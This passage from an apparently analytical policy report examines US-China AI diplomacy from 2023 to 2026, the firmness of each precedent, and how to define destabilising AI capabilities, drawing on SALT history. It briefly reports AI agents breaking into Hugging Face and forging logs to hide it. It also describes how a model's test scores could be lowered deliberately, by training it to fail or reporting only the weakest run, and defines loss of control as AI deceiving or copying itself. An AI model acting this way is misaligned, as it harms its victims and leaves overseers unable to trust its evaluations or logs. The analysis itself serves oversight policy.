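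Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and how much states had to give up explains some of them nearly as well. The anti-satellite pledge required states to give up little and was also easy to monitor, so we can't tell from its record which mattered more. Russia carried out its 2021 test knowing that the whole world would see the debris, so visibility did little to restrain it. NotPetya caused damage in dozens of countries, but Western governments took eight months to name a culprit and then imposed limited penalties. In 2015, by contrast, Washington could show China evidence of theft and had sanctions ready, and China promised to give up something it valued. After imposing tariffs in 2018, the United States still had the evidence but had already used much of its economic leverage.

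## What precedents exist for AI, and how firm are they?

Since 2023 governments have issued more than a dozen statements about restraint in AI, but Washington and Beijing have rarely made the same promise in the same words. A precedent works by shaping what each side expects of the other, so a promise that only one of them acknowledges starts out weak. A promise is firmer if it is specific, because a government can explain away a vague one, and if keeping it means giving something up. It is also firmer once a new leader has kept it. Of the two countries, only the United States has changed leaders since 2023, with Trump succeeding Biden in January 2025.

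### Declarations at summits

The first attempts to set precedents for AI concerned its military use. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to use military AI responsibly, but the call contained almost no commitments.

At the same meeting, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The final version, from November 2023, lists ten measures. Among other things, states should review new systems for compliance with the laws of war, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Nearly 60 states eventually endorsed the declaration,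 but China and Russia did not.

The February draft had also asked states to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment in 2022. The United States dropped the clause, the most specific promise in the draft, from the final version that other countries signed.

The clause returned in September 2024, when 61 states, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the second REAIM summit in Seoul. China attended but declined to sign. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed a list of 20 principles, and both the United States and China refused. The principles were modest, covering human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, testing and training.

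Civilian summits produced a different pattern, as the main texts show:

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **REAIM call to action, February 2023** | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| **US Political Declaration, 2023** | Issued it | Did not endorse |
| **Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023** | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| **REAIM blueprint, September 2024** | Endorsed | Declined |
| **Paris summit statement, February 2025** | Declined | Endorsed |
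| **REAIM principles, February 2026** | Declined | Declined |
| **New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026** | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| **Carolina Principles, September 2026** | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| **Paris Call, November 2026** | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The texts that both governments accepted required little of them. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the problem together. The New Delhi declaration relied on voluntary projects.

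The Carolina Principles, by contrast, are a precedent that either government could cite against a future proposal for binding limits. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that China signed them at a G20 innovation meeting in North Carolina and that their purpose is to discourage rules written specifically for AI.

The Paris Call came closer to the small steps that supporters recommend. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have models tested externally "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google, Meta and the two leading AI powers did not sign.

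Large majorities at the United Nations have supported non-binding resolutions on military AI. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 159 to 2 to apply international law to military AI and to collect governments' views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against. A year later the United States voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons after supporting a similar one in 2024. It also joined Russia in opposing a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* includes it in a series of meetings that showed the United States and China moving apart.

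Biden's officials wrote the Political Declaration and backed the Seoul blueprint, but Trump's officials refused to endorse the next text in the series. Endorsing a declaration had required so little of the United States that a new president could abandon the approach without reversing any policy.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials held the first and only round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two delegations had different responsibilities. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, with support from the ministries and agencies that regulate technology. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, which included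 officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies.

Each government's choice of leader reflected what it wanted. Beijing wanted to cooperate on AI, much as it had on climate change, to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted to discuss particular risks. American officials complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on chips. They also disagreed about who should write any rules. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, while the Americans were reluctant to use words as firm as "rules" or "standards".

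The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But the two sides issued separate accounts, produced no joint statement or project, and held no second round under Biden.

Six months later, at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their officials had not reached such an agreement, but unofficial talks had prepared the way for it. Both governments included the affirmation in their own accounts of the meeting. It was the first time the leaders of the two countries had agreed on any limit to what AI may do.

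The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the commitment that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022 also covered the steps that inform that decision. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would still be in control of the decision in the ordinary sense. The two leaders didn't define control or say how either country would show that it was keeping the promise.

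Both governments also had to give up little to make the statement. The United States had already adopted a stricter policy, and there is no evidence that China planned to let a machine order a nuclear attack. Xi's promise was still useful because China had signed neither the Political Declaration nor the Seoul blueprint. The line is also simple enough to be a focal point in Schelling's sense. If one government announced that it was automating its launch decisions, everyone would recognise the breach.

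### Beijing, May 2026

The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president. For more than a year after Trump returned to office, the two governments argued about chips and computing power and showed little interest in a dialogue on safety. Singer, whose essay appeared just before Trump's visit to Beijing, considered the earlier dialogues failures but thought the next one could be different.

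Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between the two governments. The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Americans got their information from two television interviews, which Geopolitechs reproduces.

Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails. He said it was hard to adopt them while the two countries were competing, but added that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to ensure "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". This goal is easier to agree on than restraint between rivals, because neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have a frontier model and neither would have to slow its own work.

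The wider summit texts also differed. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that Washington "came away advertising deals" while Beijing advertised a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity" because each leader could present the meeting at home as a success. Such ambiguity helps governments reach an agreement but makes it less useful as a precedent, because each side can later cite its own version.

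In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Stanford's DigiChina project asked specialists about the visit and called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

### The September talks

By September both governments had more reason to meet. In July nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide the break-in by forging logs. China's cyberspace regulator publicly warned of extreme risks of losing control of AI. Chen reported on 4 September that the two countries were preparing their first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return, with Bessent leading the American side. Chen's sources said Chinese officials saw the talks as one of the main results they wanted from Xi's coming visit to Washington.

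The American agenda was mostly about hacking. Officials wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks carried out by AI, and proposed asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. They also planned to raise distillation, which means training a model on the output of a more advanced one. They accused Chinese companies of using it to copy American models. Singer told Chen that Chinese officials doubted the United States regulated its own frontier models strictly enough. A blog linked to Chinese state media said any limits should apply equally to both countries' models.

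The two sides' aims matched better than they had in Geneva, because each now wanted something from the other that concerned AI itself. The Chinese complaint also had some basis. In June Trump had signed an order creating voluntary cybersecurity reviews of frontier models before release, but by early September his administration had not published the criteria. American officials who offered to exchange testing methods would have had few official rules to show.

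The talks were held the weekend before the summit, alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", language close to the Chinese description of Geneva. Berkowitz reported that Bessent focused on the incident channel. The two governments gave AI senior attention by assigning it to trade officials, but they also tied it to a negotiation that could fail for other reasons.

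### The September texts compared

Xi's state visit ended on 25 September, and each government then published a list of results. The American list is in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the Chinese one is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The wording on AI is so similar that the negotiators almost certainly agreed on it together. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two passages, which differ in a few places:

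| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the technology** | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| **Status of the dialogue** | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| **Purpose of the dialogue** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

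The difference in dates could have mattered, because the US Treasury had said earlier in the month that the two sides "may meet in October", and a meeting then would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one.

More oddly, the two governments' accounts differ on what they agreed to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's list contains no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

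American officials have since used the new name consistently. In September the White House website listed "Lead the World in AI" among its top priorities. By the time it published *ICYMI* (2026), a release on Trump's interview from Shenzhen, it had changed this to "Lead the World in SI". For now the two terms mean the same thing in these agreements. But most English speakers who write about AI use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person. A future administration that read the word that way could argue that almost nothing happening today is an "SI incident", although the Chinese text would still cover those events.

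The texts' omissions matter more than the name. Neither text defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the earlier American proposal was for alerts about incidents that threaten national security, a condition that neither text includes.

The AI channel is also separate from the two countries' military links. In a separate paragraph, Xinhua lists an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the regular contacts as an attempt to make the leaders' good relations more durable.

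Officials on the two sides then described the dialogue very differently. Officials in Beijing presented it as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, in the words of The Express Tribune's headline, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, supported talking but wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Supporters of a treaty value a small step because it might lead to a larger one, but within days of the agreement Kratsios had publicly ruled out a larger one.

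### Shenzhen

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. In a speech in New York nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue, which aimed to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models and discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also warned Americans to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

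On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, still described a friendly encounter. Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

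The meeting went ahead despite a dispute over chips, so such a dispute need not stop the leaders from talking about AI. The two subjects may still be linked, and the timing broke Osgood's rule against mixing conciliation with threats.

In public, Trump rejected global AI regulation and warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

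The news came the next day. Back in Washington, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the pledge from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
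- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

How much the pledge would require depends on which of Bessent's sentences is correct. If humans had to take part in any military decision an AI system makes, both countries would have to change weapons they already own. Many warships, for example, carry guns that can detect and shoot at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule about launching major operations would change almost nothing, since no government starts one without somebody ordering it.

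Even the strictest version requires only that a human be "involved", whereas the Lima statement required human control. An officer who approves a target from a computer's list every few seconds is involved, but probably isn't really deciding anything.

The pledge does not appear in the Chinese account of the meeting, a Xinhua summary reprinted in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi tells Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI, and should ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The summary does not mention military decisions, and Xi's statement appears as his own view of what the countries should do, not as something they agreed on.

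Xi's principle and Bessent's pledge overlap but differ. Xi's covers all AI, civilian and military, but the summary includes no practical requirements. Xi had used almost the same words in Washington in September, so they may be a standard Chinese phrase rather than the result of a negotiation. Bessent's pledge covers only armed forces but is closer to a rule. An army that kept an off switch but let its machines choose their own targets could follow Xi's principle, but it would break the first version of Bessent's pledge.

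The gap has several possible explanations. The leaders may have agreed on something in conversation that Chinese officials chose not to publish, perhaps because their armed forces had not approved it. Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into an agreement. Or Chinese officials may think that "under human control" already covers military decisions. The public record does not show which explanation is correct. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

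It is also a little strange that a Treasury Secretary made the announcement. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, so he was well placed to know what the leaders said, but he commands no forces. Because the pledge concerns military decisions, it would be firmer if the Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry had repeated it.

In the same interview, Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two statements are consistent if the pledge is purely about crisis stability, meaning that it would keep a machine from starting a battle without requiring either government to slow its development of AI.

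### The November exchange and Miami

The dialogue's next exchange was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the exchange had not yet happened as of 17 November, and that the two governments had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December, there was no public report of a session separate from the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may regard that conversation as the exchange.

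The ambiguity is minor, but it affects how seriously to take the dialogue. The date was the most specific commitment in the September agreement and one of the few that outsiders could check. The annual reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement were also private, but the two navies kept holding them even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The dialogue has not yet become routine in that way, as there is no public record of its first scheduled session.

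Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Officials have described only trade business for the meeting. The leaders have to finish cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what to do about their tariff truce, which Ng reported will end on 10 January 2027. Neither government has announced an agenda item on AI.

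A broad agreement at the G20 summit is unlikely because the United States, the host, has used its presidency to ask members not to write rules for AI. China has signed the Carolina Principles. The two countries' leaders could still say more about their bilateral steps, since the Shenzhen pledge needs a text and the incident channel needs staff.

### How firm each precedent is

Judged by the four features set out at the start, the main precedents between the two countries compare as follows:

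| Precedent | Same words from both sides | Specific | Costly to keep | Survived a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **REAIM texts, 2023 to 2026** | Only in 2023 | No in 2023, somewhat more later | Very little | No, the United States withdrew its support |
| **Geneva dialogue, 2024** | No, separate accounts | No | No | No, it lapsed |
| **Lima statement on nuclear use, 2024** | Yes | Yes on the decision, silent on the advice behind it | Little | Yes, so far |
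| **Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026** | Nearly | Only on the date | Little | Not yet tested |
| **Pledge on military decisions, Shenzhen, 2026** | No | Three versions | Depends on the version | Not yet tested |

The Lima statement is the firmest precedent. Both sides published it, the limit it sets is easy to understand, and the Trump administration has not publicly withdrawn it. The American vote in 2025 against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command doesn't count as a withdrawal, because a government can oppose a resolution without rejecting its central idea. Still, the statement's survival is weak evidence of commitment, because a new president has no reason to abandon a promise that forbids only what nobody wants to do. Whether either government could check the other's compliance is a separate problem.

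The dialogue, by contrast, has had to be started afresh each time. Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks in 2023, and their officials met once, in Geneva. In May 2026 Guo again announced that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue, and in September both governments presented its establishment as a new achievement. The Geneva round had left no text, secretariat or schedule, so Trump's officials inherited nothing they would have had to dismantle. The September agreement is better in this respect because it has matching language and created a channel that someone will have to run. If officials in both capitals come to rely on that channel, a later president will find it harder to let it lapse.

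The pledge that Bessent described is currently the weakest of the bilateral precedents, but it would matter most if it were firm, because AI is spreading through conventional forces much faster than through nuclear command. An American official who accused China of breaking it could cite only Bessent's interview, and a Chinese official could answer with Xinhua's summary. The two governments could firm up the pledge in Miami by publishing one sentence in matching English and Chinese, but they would first have to agree on whether it covers "any" military decision or a "major" one.

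## Can rivals agree on which AI capabilities are destabilising?

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to turn launchers for light intercontinental missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but they never settled what made a missile heavy. The commitment is in Article II of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the part of SALT I that froze the number of launchers. American negotiators wanted it because they feared that missiles the size of the SS-9, the largest in the Soviet arsenal, would replace older and smaller ones.

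The Soviet delegation maintained that the agreement did not need to define a heavy missile. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation said it would count as heavy any missile "significantly greater" in volume than the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet side made clear that it disagreed, and later began deploying the SS-19, which was much bigger than the light missile it replaced and could carry six warheads. The United States raised the matter early in 1975. But the State Department conceded, in a report printed with a 1979 U.S. Senate hearing, that deploying the SS-19 was not a violation.

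The two sides did set a numerical limit for a related promise not to enlarge missile silos significantly. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* shows Henry Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, still bargaining over the promise's wording at the Moscow summit. The delegations settled on an increase of no more than 10 to 15 per cent in a silo's dimensions. They could still argue over what this allowed, because a silo 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper holds 52 per cent more.

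American officials still listed the heavy missile among the unresolved issues in a negotiating paper of November 1975, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. SALT II, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, defined it in June 1979 as a missile whose launch weight or payload exceeded that of the heaviest light missile already deployed. By then that was the SS-19, so the missile that had caused the complaint set the upper limit for light missiles. The treaty also limited growth in a silo's volume to 32 per cent, the increase that results from making a silo 15 per cent wider but no deeper.

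Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner on the joint body that handled SALT disputes, told senators that the statement on heavy missiles "clearly had no effect". He thought another American statement might have done harm. In 1972 the United States had said it would not object to air-defence radars tracking missiles for safety at test ranges. When American officials later questioned such tracking by a Soviet radar, the Soviet side pointed to that exemption.

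Definitions determine which weapons an arms control commitment covers. For AI, they would determine which models developers must test, which events governments must report and which acts both sides must avoid. The September 2026 agreement does not define "incident", so neither government can yet be sure what it has promised.

### What each side has singled out

The United States made its clearest choice in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It requires officials to build a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access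 for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The order sets no threshold for biological weapons or loss of control.

China's list is much longer. A national standards committee and the country's computer emergency centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in the framework. These risks include extremists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, criminals training malicious models from open-weight ones, and humans losing control of advanced systems. Its suggested remedies include keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and installing "circuit breakers"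 for extreme situations.

The Chinese framework isn't binding either, and Sheehan and Singer think it is aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. It may still matter more than its status suggests, because the same committee drafted a plan for technical standards within four months of the first version. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-made content, have since taken effect.

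*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) surveys rules and proposals from many countries and finds four recurring concerns: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. Washington and Beijing do share concerns, but fewer than the title suggests. Much of the American evidence comes from state laws in California and New York and from a draft bill in Congress, while the federal order covers only cyber escalation.

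On the five capabilities that come up most often in proposals for US-China talks, the two countries' positions are:

| Capability | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyber attack** | The only capability with a threshold under the June order | In the framework, as a form of misuse |
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | Outside the June order | In the framework, with limits on training data |
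| **Loss of control** | In some state laws, outside the June order | In the framework, with emergency controls |
| **AI that improves AI** | A concern of company staff, with no federal threshold | At most a part of loss of control |
| **AI in nuclear command** | Human control over the decision to use weapons (Lima, 2024) | The same |

The United States has therefore chosen to measure cyber capability, the hardest one to discuss with China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that Chinese hacking of American infrastructure makes any exchange on cyber tools especially sensitive. It considers weapons of mass destruction a more promising place to start, because neither government wants terrorists to have them. American officials also have experience in this area, as the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for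 nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. But the agency runs those tests in a top-secret setting, so this subject is sensitive too.

Chinese and American warnings about "loss of control" can refer to different dangers. In one passage that Sheehan and Singer quote, the Chinese drafters warn of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to weapons, meaning that dangerous knowledge might spread to the wrong people. American researchers usually mean that an AI system might escape its operators. The Chinese drafters also discuss this second danger, so an official who agreed to cooperate on "loss of control" could have either in mind.

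It is even harder to agree on limits for AI that improves AI. Such AI could make models advance faster than people can understand them. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development. But each company also hopes to get ahead by automating research, so a threshold would mark both a security risk and a commercial lead.

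The United States and China already affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in their Lima statement. They could extend that principle to the warning systems that inform a launch decision, but each would then have to disclose something about how its own systems work.

### A threshold that only one side knows

Officials finished the framework for testing American models by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, outsiders still did not know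 which models it covered or whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does, joint testing with China would need an exception.

The secrecy has a serious purpose because, as Asia Society explains, a public threshold could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. If the NSA announced that a model becomes dangerous once it can break a particular kind of defence, rivals would learn which defences the agency considers worth breaking and perhaps which it can already break.

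But rivals can't share a threshold that one of them keeps secret. Chinese officials can't report that a model has crossed a threshold they have never seen. If Washington accused a Chinese company of crossing it, Beijing couldn't check the accusation. American officials could also move the threshold without telling anyone. Schelling's focal points work only because each side knows that the other sees the same limit.

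Beijing can roughly guess which AI capabilities Washington considers destabilising. The US government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese analysts can compare these models with others that companies released freely. However, US officials may have had other reasons for restricting them, and a guess about American policy does not oblige China to follow it.

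It is also unclear who would negotiate a shared threshold. Asia Society finds that neither government has an agency with both the skill to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main American testing body, can only advise, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. China's closest counterpart is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although some of its members do.

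### Two glossaries

Experts in unofficial talks have worked on the vocabulary for longer than the governments have. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's CISS began a dialogue on AI and security in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The participants decided to write parallel American and Chinese glossaries so that each side could see what the other meant. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American one, began with mostly military vocabulary.

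Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the two teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks at a round of talks in Munich in February 2025, and that each team defined nine of them. The American team defined loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them, improves itself or copies itself. This definition would not cover the spread of weapons knowledge.

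Some of the older entries could help with the pledge on military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting. The American glossary has a three-part test for "meaningful human control" over weapons. Operators must make informed and conscious decisions, they must know enough about the target and the weapon to act lawfully, and the weapon must be designed, and the operators trained, for effective control. An operator who approved a computer's targets every few seconds would probably fail the first part. The two governments could use this test to define what it means for a human to be "involved".

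The numbers in the glossary are less useful. The American team defined a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or liveable environment unusable. Twenty per cent is about 68 million Americans or 280 million Chinese. A cyberattack that blacked out several large cities would fall far short of these thresholds, yet it could easily start a war. A government that waited for a catastrophe in this sense before warning its rival would therefore warn it much too late.

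The two teams established how some experts on each side use certain terms, which helps interpreters and negotiators avoid disputes caused by misunderstanding. They did not produce a shared text, and the American team says that official policy will supersede its definitions. The American glossary also has no entry for "cyberattack" or "AI incident", the two terms the governments most need for their new channel.

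### The "genuine security threat"

In September 2026 a think tank tried to move from vocabulary to policy. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five results for that month's talks:

- a "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require both countries to slow development
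- a working group on how each side uses tests and restrictions to control the pace
- a joint declaration that researchers should publish their work on keeping AI under control
- a statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control.

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post in which China Central Television, the state broadcaster, asked Washington to separate such threats from "merely technological competition". Building on that wording is sensible because Beijing would find it harder to reject its own side's language. The Center for American Progress recommended starting with a narrow definition and widening it later, but it didn't draft one, and it acknowledged that either side could always find a way to refuse.

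The governments adopted something like the first proposal, but not the definition. One likely obstacle is what the definition would oblige them to do. If a "genuine security threat" required both countries to slow down, the one in the lead would want the term to cover almost nothing. Both could accept the same definition more easily if it only required them to call each other, so they may need to define incidents for the channel before they can define threats that justify a slowdown.

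The Chinese broadcaster's second condition was that American rules be "equally effective" against American companies. It wanted the United States to publish how it identifies dangerous models and to submit its companies to outside audits. The Center for American Progress considers this mostly achieved, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require audits from 2028. That seems too generous, because a state audit law does not reveal the NSA's threshold, and the federal framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so it gives Beijing no rule that already applies to both countries.

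### Three ways to draw the line

Suppose the two governments agreed to test every model with "serious cyber capability" and to tell each other about it. They could define the phrase by the computing power used in training, by a test score or by what a model has actually done.

A computing threshold might cover any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. GCSP finds this figure in South Korea's rules and reports similar ones in the Chinese framework and the American draft bill. However, Sheehan and Singer describe the Chinese grading system as high-level and based on a model's intelligence and the nature and scale of its use. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days. Developers can calculate the total before training starts, and officials can set the limit without revealing anything about hacking.

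Developers could easily avoid this threshold. They could train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, or give an open-weight model below the threshold extra training in hacking. The limit would also cover large models that aren't especially good at hacking, and it would soon be outdated. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given skill every year, developers could match the original model after three years with an eighth of the operations. GCSP therefore wants regular reviews and a second condition based on what a model can do. Even a computing total may hint at how many advanced chips a company has, which Chinese companies under export controls might not want Washington to know.

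A test would measure the skill itself, and the threshold might be breaking into 60 of 100 practice networks without human help. But the result depends on how hard the testers try. To lower the score, a developer could give the model little time, withhold useful tools or train it to fail.

A model could also score below the threshold by chance. One that succeeds on 65 per cent of such tasks in the long run would still score below 60 in about one test out of eight. If its developer ran five independent tests and reported only the lowest score, there would be a nearly even chance of that score being below 60. The two governments could require developers to report every run, but they would need a way to detect unreported ones.

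Tests also go out of date, because defenders repair the software flaws the tests use and answers leak into training data. Secrecy would slow the leaks, but the two governments could not share a test without showing each other the tasks. The most realistic tasks use flaws that nobody has repaired, and a rival could use those flaws in an attack or train its own models on them. Officials could instead exchange an easier test built from publicly known flaws, which would be safer to share but worse at identifying the most dangerous models.

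The remaining option is to define the capability by its effects. A model might meet the definition once it had broken into an outside organisation's network with little human direction. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify. This definition would still work as models change, because it applies to a break-in by any kind of model, and nobody would have to share a test. GCSP recommends a similar list of reportable incidents.

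However, it would work only after the damage had begun. If the model was open-weight, thousands of people might already have copies. Hackers could hide AI's role, and a government could blame its own operation on criminals. Intruders who kept quiet, as the Volt Typhoon group did for years in American networks, might produce no effect that anyone noticed. Reporting an attack in detail would also reveal the victim's weak points and how it had detected the intruder.

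The two governments could close some of the gaps by combining these drafts, using computing power to decide which models to test and incidents to identify models they had missed. They would still need a test between those two steps, and the NSA keeps the American version of that test secret.

### Is it better to leave the words vague?

Given these difficulties, negotiators may be tempted to leave the terms undefined. Governments can then sign sooner, and a general phrase does not go out of date when the technology changes. It also avoids giving each side an exact limit that it can go right up to. If American negotiators had insisted on defining a heavy missile in 1972, they might have lost the freeze on launchers as well.

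Vague terms did little harm in several other SALT disputes. In 1973 the United States saw the Soviet Union building silos of a new design, which would have broken the freeze if they were for missiles. After long discussions in the joint commission and further intelligence, American officials accepted that the silos were control posts. When the Soviet Union complained that American shelters hid missile silos from satellites, the United States made the shelters smaller and later stopped using them. The two governments had years to argue over these disputes in a standing body.

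Critics reply that vague wording only postpones the dispute. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that Moscow had deliberately left terms in SALT I undefined because this served its interests. The SS-19 case fits that view but doesn't prove it. By the time American officials objected, the Soviet Union was installing the missiles in silos and had much less reason to compromise than before signing.

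An AI incident would allow far less time. Officials might have hours to resolve a disagreement over whether an event should be reported through the new channel, possibly while an attack was spreading through a power grid. A government that stayed silent because it read "incident" narrowly could appear to be hiding something. Graybeal told the senators that a doubt left to fester "will become a boil", so an arms control agreement survives only if its members raise doubts early.

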